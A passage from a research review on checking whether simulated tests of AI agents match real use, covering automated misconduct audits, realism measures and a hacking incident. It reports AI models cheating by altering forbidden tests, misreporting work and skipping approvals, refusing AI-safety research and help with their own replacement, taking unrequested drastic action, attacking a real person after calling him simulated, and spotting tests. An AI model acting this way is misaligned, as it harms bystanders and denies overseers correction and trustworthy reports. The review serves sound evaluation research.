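| Larger model, after the small one | 3% | 34% |
| Larger model, after itself | 74% | 86% |
| Small model, after the larger one | 8% | 39% |

When a different model took over early, its first action usually departed from the record. A tester who read the rest of the record would therefore be judging the new model by the results of commands it never ran. But the small model often departed from its own record too, even with random choice switched off, because of how the software ran it. Without those same-model runs, Gonuguntla would have attributed differences caused by the software to the change of model. Seshadri and colleagues' politeness experiment needed a similar control.

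The models in Gonuguntla's study solved at most 3 per cent of the tasks, so the study provides little evidence of how often replay would give the wrong final result. A stronger agent might follow another strong agent's path for longer, or take a different route from the start.

Evaluators can rebuild more of the environment. *Trace2Eval* (2026) reconstructs a user's files from a recorded session, then reruns the original commands to check that they give the recorded results. That check covers only what the first agent touched. If the new agent opens a folder that the first one ignored, the folder's contents may be missing or invented. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) avoids this by saving the complete state of the conversation and environment at important points, so that a later run can resume from there. Saving the complete state is straightforward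 in a sandbox, but few people would let a company copy their whole computer during ordinary work.

Replay can also remove a cue by accident. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives models transcripts of agent sessions to see whether they can distinguish real use from tests. The transcripts include the original tool calls, but the model reading them has no working tools. A model might notice this, which would make real sessions look more like tests than they did originally.

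A tester can instead add a new request to the end of a recorded session, for example one that tempts the agent to break a rule. Everything before the request is real, including the user's typing errors and half-finished files. But the request is artificial, and an agent may notice if it doesn't sound like the same user. The agent also needs a working environment to do anything more than reply.

Despite these limits, researchers can use replay to test the effect of politeness. They could take recorded conversations with real and simulated customers, delete the polite words from the customers' messages, and have the agent write its next reply from both the original and the edited versions. This would measure the effect of the same cue in both settings without the expense of recruiting anyone new. It would show whether the agent's next reply changed, but not whether the customer eventually got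 the right refund.

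## Changing cues in simulated tests of AI misconduct

Recorded conversations reveal little about misconduct that almost never occurs in them, such as an agent sabotaging its employer's research or tampering with the program that shuts it down. Developers want to know about such behaviour before it happens, so they have to invent situations that might provoke it. They increasingly use another language model to fill in the details.

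In an automated audit, one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers and outside testers increasingly rely on tools such as Petri, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in 2025. A researcher gives Petri a seed instruction, such as to find out whether a coding agent will cheat when it can't finish a task honestly. The auditor writes the target's background instructions, chooses its tools and plays the user. When the target opens a file or runs a command, the auditor makes up the result. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. If the target refuses or says that it is in a test, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else, so one audit may have several branches.

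Everything in an audit is text, so researchers can add or remove a cue by editing a few sentences. But they usually have no real-world data to compare the results with. For example, nobody has a hundred real agents helping to train their own replacements and another hundred doing the same work without the threat of replacement. Most audits therefore have only two of the four observations in a matched ablation, one fewer than Alm's study of VTI's motion platform. They can show how a cue affects behavior in the simulation, but not which version of the simulation is closer to real use.

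### Measuring how realistic an audit looks

Without real behaviour for comparison, researchers measure whether models can tell an audit from real use. The simplest measure is stated suspicion, the share of audits in which the target model writes, in its answers or reasoning, that it may be in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without saying so. The rate can also overstate the problem, since *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models often mention the possibility of a test and later reason confidently as though the situation is real.

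An auditor can also lower the rate of voiced suspicion without making the simulation more convincing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried having the auditor go back and rewrite its last message whenever the target voiced suspicion, a method they later abandoned. Suspicion became rarer in the final branches, but some of that drop may have come from discarding the branches in which the target voiced it.

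They preferred the realism win rate, which OpenAI also used for its simulated Codex sessions. Here it is the share of pairings in which a judge model judges the audit more realistic than a transcript from real use, and guessing would again give 50 per cent. Asking the judge to score each transcript's realism separately works less well. When Kissane and colleagues did this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as tests.

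The win rate depends heavily on the judge. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, each target model also judged its own audits. Ordinary Petri audits won 3 per cent of pairings with Opus 4.7 as judge, 12 per cent with Sonnet 4.6 and 66 per cent with Haiku 4.5. Haiku, the least capable of the three, therefore rated the audit as more realistic than its real counterpart in most pairings.

The win rate also depends on which real transcripts are used for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, those with a harmful user request tended to lose. An audit about a harmful request therefore shouldn't be expected to win 50 per cent of comparisons with ordinary coding sessions. A fairer standard would be the win rate of real transcripts with harmful requests against the same sessions.

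Both measures are forms of face validity, with the model in place of the driver. Alm's drivers rated the simulator similarly overall with the motion on and off, although they steered differently. A model's opinion of an audit may be just as poor a guide to its behaviour. Face validity matters more here than in driving research, because a model that recognises a test may behave better for that reason alone.

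### Giving the auditor real materials

Kissane and colleagues wanted to make coding audits look less artificial. In each of their five scenarios, the target had to fix a real bug, but the program's tests included one that no legitimate fix could pass. The user asked the target not to change the tests. Changing them anyway is a form of reward hacking, meaning satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. In one version of the audits, the auditor could use a library of real background instructions, tool definitions and program code instead of inventing its own.

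The library raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent but didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often with the library, but the estimates were very uncertain.

This is weak evidence that realism makes no difference to cheating. With 50 audits of each kind, if the target cheated in about half of them, a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 16 percentage points each way, even if the audits were independent. The seed instructions also told the auditor to try other wordings if the target behaved well, and to stop once it cheated. This persistence can hide the effect of a cue that would otherwise have reduced cheating.

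The library also changed several cues together. In one scenario examined more closely, the judge less often cited excessive neatness, unrealistic user behaviour or artificial pressure as its reason for spotting the audit. It slightly more often cited contradictory tool results, probably because real program code is harder for an auditor to track. Pressure is a particular problem because it might itself lead a model to cheat. The researchers also told the judge that assessed reward hacking to ignore cases where the user had applied pressure, so a more realistic user could have increased the number of cases that counted. The study used real sessions only as a standard for how the simulations should look, and it doesn't establish how often Sonnet 4.5 alters a real user's tests.

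Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison of two changes, improved seed instructions and a filter that made the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Researchers tested each change separately and then both together on ten models. For the Claude models, stated suspicion fell by a median of 21.7 per cent with the new instructions, 37.2 per cent with the filter and 47.3 per cent with both.

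Most kinds of misconduct remained about as common as before, but several models were less likely to take drastic action that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the more realistic audits presented the opportunity for such action later and surrounded it with mundane material, so some models missed or ignored it. The lower rate may therefore partly reflect models that never opened the incriminating email, rather than models that read it and decided not to act. Scoring only the audits in which the target model read the email would help to distinguish these cases, although models that read everything may differ in other ways too. Real incriminating emails are presumably also buried in mundane material, so the lower rate may be closer to the real-world rate, but there is no real-world figure to check it against.

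### Refining every action

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further by having the target's own model criticise the audit as it took place. At each turn, their method works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts four possible actions, such as a message from the user or the result of a command.
2. A copy of the target model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft, and a copy of the target keeps whichever version seems more realistic. The auditor and the copy repeat this once.
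4. The four surviving drafts compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and only the winner goes to the target.

They ran 149 seed instructions on four models, with and without this refinement. A judge also scored how concerning the target's behaviour was.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, refined audits | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
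| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

Even at the best of these win rates, the judge spotted the audit about three times in four. Copies of the same model chose the actions and judged the finished transcripts, so part of the gain may reflect what that particular model rates as realistic. This matters less here because the aim is to make the tests seem realistic to that same model, but a different judge might rate the transcripts as less realistic.

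The transcripts suggest that the differences in the last column reflect changes in the style of the audits rather than the effect of realism. For every target, refinement made the audits longer, less blunt and more gradual, and the models responded differently to those changes. If realism were the cause, three models would have been hiding their misconduct from obvious tests, while GPT-5.5 behaved better when it was less able to recognise a test.

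In an ordinary audit, a request might be openly harmful, and Sonnet 4.6 would refuse it. The refined audits tended to make the harm part of routine work, requested by someone who seemed entitled to ask for it. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often in these cases, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. For Opus 4.8, part of the increase in misconduct came from giving in to a sympathetic user who disagreed with it. The rest came from long tasks in which it reported work it hadn't done or skipped a required approval. It had fewer opportunities to do this in the ordinary audits, which were shorter, and some of the approval rules existed only because the refined instructions had introduced them.

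GPT-5.5's misconduct in ordinary audits consisted largely of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had no one else to turn to. The refined audits never combined these three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. The refined audits also removed the blunt harmful requests that GPT-5.5 had complied with more often than the other models.

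An invented example shows how this can produce a large change even if realism has no effect. Suppose that a model goes along with 5 per cent of blunt harmful requests and 25 per cent of subtle ones, whether or not it suspects a test. If 80 per cent of the requests in ordinary audits are blunt, and refinement reduces this to 20 per cent, the rates of misconduct are

Ordinary audits: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

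Refined audits: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%

Misconduct more than doubles because the model faces different requests. To isolate the effect of realism, a researcher would have to keep the request, pressure and opportunity the same and change only the signs that the situation is artificial.

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured part of this problem by scoring how closely each audit followed its seed instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, refinement reduced the score from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models. To find out why, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, as the target, the critic or the model that chose between drafts. The audits followed their instructions closely again only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. When criticising drafts, GPT-5.5 took the audit's purpose into account about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. The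 ablation was well designed because it changed only one role at a time, though it included only ten audits of each kind. Refinement can also change the temptation an audit offers without changing its subject, and GPT-5.5's misconduct fell even in audits that stayed close to their instructions, so straying from the subject doesn't explain the whole fall.

The refinement is expensive, so the researchers also spent a similar amount on giving the auditor more turns and more branches. The worst branch of each of these audits contained more misconduct than the refined audits did, but looked much less realistic. The figures also can't be compared with real use, because they come from only the worst branch of each audit. With Sonnet 4.6, each audit typically had eight branches. If each branch had an independent 10 per cent chance of misconduct, 57 per cent of audits would have misconduct in at least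 one branch.

A second technique, DISH, changes the software around the target rather than the auditor's actions. It runs the target inside a real coding agent such as Claude Code, with that product's own background instructions, tools and automatic reminders. The auditor still invents the user's messages and the results of commands. On a set of coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, but to no more than 3 per cent for the other four models. Stated suspicion stayed about the same, so the two measures of realism gave different results. The average score for concerning behaviour rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell slightly for two other models. DISH changes fewer things about the request than refinement does, so it is a better test of whether the surroundings act as a cue. But real software also gives the target different tools, and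 there are no real-world scores here either.

### An unrealistic environment or an unusual task

A model may suspect it is being tested because a file looks fake or because the task is one nobody would normally request. Souly and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of suspicion, the first driven by the environment and the second by the task. This matters because an unusual task might arouse the same suspicion in real use, and if so, the suspicion doesn't make the test unrepresentative.

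To separate the effect of the task from that of the environment, the researchers started from real Claude Code sessions by the Institute's staff. A model summarised what the staff had asked for, and an auditor with realistic instructions and tools simulated the same tasks. The task was roughly the same in both settings, but only one environment was real. Most models did worse than chance at telling which session was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. But models could still easily pick out audits in which the model being tested had a chance to sabotage safety research. In their reasoning, they often cited how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

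These pairs nearly provide the real-world comparison that audits lack, at least for ordinary work. Souly and colleagues used them to test whether models could recognise a simulation, but a researcher could also compare how agents behaved in the real and simulated sessions. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, so the cleanest comparison would be with simulated sessions by that model. More recent models are better at recognising simulations. When Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message, neither refinement nor DISH alone brought the win rate to 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

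Kissane and colleagues found that the task can matter more than the environment. In one scenario, the target learned that a newer model would replace it and had a chance to prevent its own shutdown. Even with the library of real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario to make it more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library then raised it only to 19.3 per cent. As with refinement, the rewriting may have changed how tempting the scenario was as well as how plausible it was.

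They also had Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answer the opening messages of real conversations in which users had asked for something harmful. About 1 per cent of the time, the models' output included a statement that they might be in a test. The task itself can therefore prompt suspicion even when the request is genuine, though it seldom did with these requests.

Souly and colleagues also removed parts of their sabotage scenarios. The target played a research assistant at an AI company and was asked to help change or monitor a model. In the standard version, that model was the target itself, which might see the work as a threat to replace it. In another version, it was a different model. Switching to a different model made no overall difference to how often the targets refused to help. But the threat had also made Opus 4.5 more suspicious, so removing it changed both the threat and the suspicion,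 and their effects on refusals could have offset each other. A target might also have suspected that the other model was its replacement.

The purpose of the research had a much larger effect. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with work such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, but refused far less often when the aim was something like better mathematics. Because the cue here is the task itself, the result shows what the models objected to rather than how they react to an artificial environment.

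In another version, the researchers stopped urging the auditor to find misconduct. Opus 4.5 then refused slightly more often and Sonnet 4.5 less often. The urging, which the targets never saw, had sometimes led the auditor to change the task. For example, the auditor turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught models to do pupils' homework without helping them learn, which the targets sometimes refused to support.

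The researchers couldn't learn much about sabotage from any of these changes. They found no confirmed case of it in any version, so no change could have lowered the rate. They also couldn't tell from this whether the models were trustworthy or were waiting for a safer opportunity.

There is a little evidence about refusals from real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of the Institute's researchers format text for the study itself. It also refused to edit transcripts to make models think they were in real use, until the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important. Opus 4.5 refused the second task even with the explanation. Adding the file changed a cue in real use, but the researcher made only one attempt per condition. These cases show that the refusals aren't purely a product of the simulation, but not how common they are or whether a threat of replacement affects them.

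### Telling a model that its target is real

A test that went wrong made an audit-like experiment possible in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a software project whose owner was not involved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the owner as a simulated character.

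If the model attacked only because it misunderstood the situation, correcting the misunderstanding should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 clarifications, and let the model continue. The clarifications stated or implied that the owner was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. A second model simulated the results of the first model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the owner and the limits of the exercise.

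After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked as often as before, including in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

With only 25 replays, the experiment could have missed a fall in the attack rate from 100 per cent to about 89 per cent. If the true rate with 16 clarifications were 89 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing an attack in all 25 replays. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model could have become more hesitant and still have scored 100 per cent. The instruction not to attack clearly had a large effect, but the researchers added it on top of all the clarifications, so its effect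 alone is unknown.

The researchers also replaced words in the model's original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", that wrongly suggested the owner was simulated. They used neutral wording in every replay, including those with no clarifications, so the experiment shows the effect of adding true statements but not of removing misleading words. Some clarifications conflicted with the rest of the summary, and Mythos 5 noticed this in at least one replay. The clarifications also appeared in the model's own notes, whereas a user or developer would normally state a task's limits in the instructions.

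The clarifications may not have changed the model's view for long either. In the 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked after each turn whether the owner was real. As the task went on, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the owner was simulated, although it had received no good evidence of this. It often gave weak reasons when asked. For example, it treated signs that the owner used AI coding tools as proof that the owner was simulated, although many human programmers use them. Every such mistake that the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue its task, and they suspect that training had rewarded such reasoning. An experiment meant to change a model's belief therefore needs to check that belief throughout the task.

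In the incident, the model called a real owner simulated, but the summary in the replay described a simulated owner as real. A model that recognised the simulation would have had good reason to ignore the clarifications. This is probably not the main explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, because in a related test it stated in fewer than 10 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did so in 89 per cent, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay.

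A model's apparent beliefs depend partly on how researchers ask about them. Six of the seven models in that analysis often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the question was simply whether the owner was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models.

The incident gives a real-world rate for the behaviour but doesn't show how the clarifications would change it, since nobody could responsibly repeat the attack with a model that had been given them. Even without the clarifications, the real and replayed rates aren't comparable, because the figure of nine in 43 covers many kinds of unauthorised action across whole runs, while every replay began when the model was already about to attack.

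### Knowing it is a test and knowing it is simulated

The Institute's researchers then ran a broader audit with 100 invented hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. The later models also recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the fall in harmful attempts came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

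They distinguish this from simulation awareness, which is a model's recognition that its surroundings are artificial. A model may behave better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, but worse if it thinks nobody real can be hurt. Making an audit more realistic could therefore increase misconduct by hiding signs of the check, or reduce it by hiding signs of the simulation. The realism win rate can't distinguish these effects, because the judge has to tell a synthetic test of behaviour from a real conversation and may use either kind of sign.

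More realistic audits don't always reveal more misconduct. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) audited agents based on Google's Gemini models with a Petri-like system called Gram. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, making the environments more realistic and reducing nudges to misbehave lowered measured sabotage to near zero. Perhaps the agents had treated an obviously artificial setting as a game. But nudges also change what an agent infers people want from it, so we can't attribute the fall to realism alone. Removing every nudge isn't necessarily realistic either, since real managers sometimes press people to cut corners. Because the audits were simulated, they don't measure the real-world effect of either cue.

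Models also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model showed simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of real internal use. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model has said the situation isn't real, because it may say the same during real work.

Several similar incidents in Anthropic's own hacking tests provide a rare check of audits against real behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not warned of misconduct this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

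## Whether the test carries over to AI agents

A matched ablation of an AI agent has the same requirements as the speedometer experiment: researchers have to know the cue's effect in real use, remove the cue without changing anything else, test the same agent in both settings and measure its behaviour in the same way. Most of this is fairly easy with software, but finding out the cue's effect in real use is hard.

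An agent needs the same language model, instructions, tools, settings and any saved memory in the simulation as in the real world. OpenAI's worst forecast probably came from a difference in the software that generated the replies. Behaviour also has to be measured the same way in both settings. This mostly takes discipline, and OpenAI managed it in its forecasts. But testers often prefer measures that are available only in a test, such as whether the agent reached an answer they had stored in advance.

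Researchers can change a software environment more precisely than driving researchers can change a road. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed one thing that a successful agent had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only, and kept the instructions and the grading program the same. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. They kept only changes that broke a known solution, so a typical change would lower the success rate less. All the tasks ran in test environments, so the study supplies only the simulated half of a matched ablation.

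### The nearest attempts

Nobody seems to have published a full matched ablation of a language-model agent, with the same tasks and the same measure in simulation and in the real world, though two studies come close. A full one may well exist, since the test has no standard name to search for and companies rarely publish their product trials.

In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain describe removing a tool from the company Cursor's coding agent. The tool finds code by its meaning instead of by exact words. In an offline test with known answers, agents were on average 12.5 per cent more accurate with the tool. Cursor also ran a live trial with two groups of users, whose agents used the same model but only one group's agents had the tool. Users kept 0.3 per cent more of the agent's code when it had the tool, and 2.6 per cent more in projects with at least 1,000 files.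 Without the tool, dissatisfied follow-up requests rose by 2.2 per cent.

The tool helped in both settings, but the sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because one test measured correct answers and the other measured surviving code and complaints. The live trial also included many requests that needed no search, as Heule and colleagues point out. For a matched ablation, Cursor could select requests that need a search in both settings and have the same grader judge whether the agent found the right code. The offline tasks would also need a realistic mix of large and small projects, since the effect on surviving code was nearly nine times as large in big projects as overall.

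*VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure in simulation and on a real robot, but not the same tasks. It tested whether household agents depend on details that a person wouldn't need. For example, an instruction to heat bread in the microwave became "heat the bread". For the simulated tasks, three reviewers had to agree that each short version still meant the same thing. The model Qwen2.5-VL-72B attempted 1,303 pairs of instructions in a simulated home and controlled a small real robot arm in 270 trials.

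| Setting | Success, full instruction | Success, short instruction | Fall (points) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated home | 43.5% | 28.4% | 15.1 | 35% |
| Real robot arm | 77.8% | 45.9% | 31.9 | 41% |

The success rate fell by twice as many percentage points on the real arm as in the simulator, and Qu and colleagues conclude that missing details do more harm in the real world, where cameras and motors are less reliable. But the real tasks were simpler, so the arm had more successes to lose, and the share of successes lost was similar in both settings. If the trials were independent, a 90 per cent interval for the arm's share would run from about 30 to 50 per cent, which includes the simulator's 35 per cent. Repeating the arm's tasks in the simulator would have made the comparison much fairer.

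Deleting words can also change the task. In one of the real tasks, the arm had to take two earphones from a red and a blue cube and put them on the table. The shortened instruction left out the number of earphones and the cubes, so the arm may have failed partly because it lacked that information.

Caban instead suggests measuring how closely an agent's success rates with simulated users match its rates with real ones. This compares the rates themselves, not how cues affect them. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks a simulated environment's replies against those of a program that actually runs, which is a sensible first check but doesn't measure how an agent behaves. Zhan and colleagues cite a scale of evidence by Oefinger and colleagues (2026) whose highest level requires proof that verdicts reached in simulation hold in the real world. Oefinger and colleagues did not implement that level because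 they lacked real-world data.

### Where real-world effects could come from

Companies that serve the public already run the kind of experiment this test needs. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tries out customer-service agents on simulated customers before comparing them in live trials. In one trial, a new agent raised the share of sessions that customers completed without human help by 4.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.1 to 5.7. That estimate would be more than precise enough for a matched ablation with a 5-point margin.

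Nubank compared simulated and real scores for four versions of an earlier agent, so it changed whole agents rather than single cues. It found a correlation of r = 0.74, but with only four pairs of scores, unrelated scores would produce an r at least that far from zero about 26 per cent of the time. The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0 per cent of real conversations, compared with 22.4 per cent of simulated ones.

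Nubank could delete one line from its agent's instructions, such as a reminder to keep replies short, for a random half of its real customers and a random half of its simulated ones. This matched ablation would take little extra work, because Alcobaça and colleagues already use the same model to grade both real and simulated conversations for conciseness.

Without a randomised trial, researchers can look for natural variation in stored sessions. They could compare software projects that contain a certain warning with projects that don't, but teams that write warnings probably differ from teams that don't, just as roads with rumble strips may differ from roads without them. Comparing periods before and after a change is also risky. Williams and colleagues found that rates of unwanted behaviour often varied more during one model's release than between that model and the next, and OpenAI was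 also updating the models' background instructions over the same period.

Temporary faults are a more promising natural experiment. When an outside service fails for a few minutes, it interrupts some sessions but not others, largely regardless of what the agents are doing. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misconduct, so this cue also matters for safety. A researcher could compare interrupted and uninterrupted sessions at the same stage of similar tasks, since longer sessions leave more time for both faults and misconduct. The researcher could then insert the same error message into simulated sessions.

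The only real-world data on the most serious behaviour comes from incidents, which are very rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems and found four, one of which an earlier, narrower search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises by the same outside partner, in which the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Incidents include only cases where harm occurred, so on their own they can't show how often the same cues lead to no harm.

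An incident preserves the exact text that the model received, so researchers can change a cue and restart the model from that point. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In another incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public repository of Python software. Moderate clues that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

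These reruns start from real material, but the changed cue exists only in the rerun. They also show that one real outcome reveals little about how a model usually behaves. A third model, which Anthropic used for internal research, stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

### Arguments for and against the test

The best argument for using the test on agents is that they are easy to test repeatedly. As with a robot's control program, a researcher can start the same model from the same files a thousand times, with and without a cue. Unless the software saves a memory, the agent meets every version of the task for the first time, whereas a human driver remembers the tunnel from earlier trials.

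Those thousand runs still come from a single model, so they provide little evidence about other agents. The real-world half of the experiment is also harder to repeat, because the user reacts to what the agent does.

One objection is that the agent may notice the missing cue. A driver can see that a speedometer is covered, but a line deleted from a file leaves no visible gap. The agent could still notice the deletion if something else refers to the line, such as the project's record of past changes, so researchers should choose a cue that appears in only one place. If the agent notices the change in both the simulation and the real setting and reacts the same way, the reaction cancels out of the comparison. If the change makes the agent suspect a test in only one setting, it distorts the comparison.

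The objection that serious misconduct is too rare or too dangerous to provoke is much harder to answer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misconduct is likely, then correcting the estimate. This would help with rarity but not with danger. Nobody can responsibly remove a safeguard from a real agent to see whether it commits more sabotage, so there will be no full matched ablation for the worst behaviour.

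Models also change every few months, and the effect of a cue can change with them. In the simulated home, short instructions lowered the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.9 points and that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by 15.1 points. Zhan and colleagues say that a result applies only to the exact conditions that produced it, and that researchers must measure again if any condition changes.

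The size of a cue's effect probably won't carry over from one model to the next, but a simulation could still match the real effect for each model. If a cue lowered one model's error rate by 3 points and the next model's by 15, a good simulation would show both. A company could repeat the simulated half of the test for each new model before release and the real half during a gradual release. If the two halves matched closely for five successive models, the company could reasonably trust the simulation's forecast for the sixth, though the forecast could still be wrong.

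A simulation that reproduces the effect of a harmless cue may still be wrong about harmful acts. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If an agent reacts to a plain warning quite differently in the simulation and in real use, there is little reason to trust what the simulation shows about sabotage. To make a pass more informative, researchers could test a series of increasingly serious behaviours, from ignoring a formatting rule to skipping a required approval. If the simulation matched real use at every level, there would be more reason to trust it at the next level. Researchers would still have to assume that the match extends to acts nobody can test in real use.

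### Behaviour that depends on belief

Drivers know when they are in a simulator, yet they often respond much as they do on the road. Having the tunnel wall on the left rather than the right shifted their position by about the same amount in VTI's real and simulated tunnels, and they slowed down for Tenkink's simulated posts, which could not harm them. Perhaps steering depends more on what drivers see from moment to moment than on how much danger they think they are in. Danger may matter more for glances at a touchscreen, since extra buttons lengthened them far more in the simulator than on the motorway, where looking away was dangerous. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of these researchers varied the danger while keeping the view the same.

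A driver in a simulator remembers walking into the laboratory, whatever the screen shows. Apart from its training, a language model has only the text and images it receives, so its perceptions and its beliefs about where it is come from the same source. Given the same input and settings, it produces each reply with the same probability whether or not anything real is at stake. A simulation that copied the real input perfectly would therefore need no validation. In practice the input always differs somewhere, and the difference may change what the agent can do, what it believes, or both.

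Some agent behavior is probably like steering. An agent that corrects a command after an error message, or looks for the right file, has no obvious reason to act differently in a test. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, agents often saw signs that the environment had changed but failed to work out what was wrong. When the instructions stated the change, the agents regained much of their lost performance. Their failure looks like a lack of understanding rather than a choice, so it would probably happen in real use too.

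Other behaviour depends on what the agent thinks it is allowed to do, who is watching and who could get hurt. Likely examples are refusing a request, reporting a crime and cheating on a forbidden test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better in real use, or they might mistake it for a simulation. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company it attacked was real, so the belief that mattered in its case was about permission.

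Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on the agent's belief about whether it is in a test. In a simulation, they could tell the agent in some runs that it is being tested and in others that it is working for a real customer, and remove the cue in half the runs of each kind. If removing the cue has the same effect in both, the behaviour is more like steering in a driving simulator, and a match between the simulation and real use is more likely to last as models get better at recognising tests. The researchers would have to check that the agent believed what they told it, since Mythos 5 drifted back to calling a real person simulated.

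With the user's consent, researchers could also tell an agent doing real but harmless work that it is in a test. The agent should work on a copy of the files, in case it becomes careless. The same test would be unsafe with drivers, since it would mean persuading someone on a real motorway that the road was simulated.

### A test for a coding agent

A coding agent is a good subject for a first full test because it leaves an exact record of what it read and changed. In many software projects, a program generates some of the files from templates, and the next build overwrites any edits made to those files by hand. A suitable cue is a line in the project's notes warning that one folder contains generated files and that changes belong in the templates. The test would measure whether the agent edits a generated file. Such an edit wastes a few minutes of the user's time but does no lasting damage.

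Taking a true warning out of someone's project could make the agent work worse for that person. It would be better to recruit developers whose projects have generated files but no warning, and to add one. With their consent, the coding software would decide at random, for each session, whether to insert the warning when the agent opened the notes. The developers' own copy would stay unchanged, and they would approve each of the agent's edits before keeping it. An advantage over road tests is that the agent would not know about the experiment, whereas drivers know that researchers are watching them.

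Many sessions would give the agent no reason to touch a generated file, and including them would dilute the effect, as in Cursor's trial. The researchers should therefore choose sessions based on the opening request and the state of the project, before anyone knows which sessions have the warning. A pilot should show that the warning has a large effect and that the mistake is neither very rare nor nearly universal.

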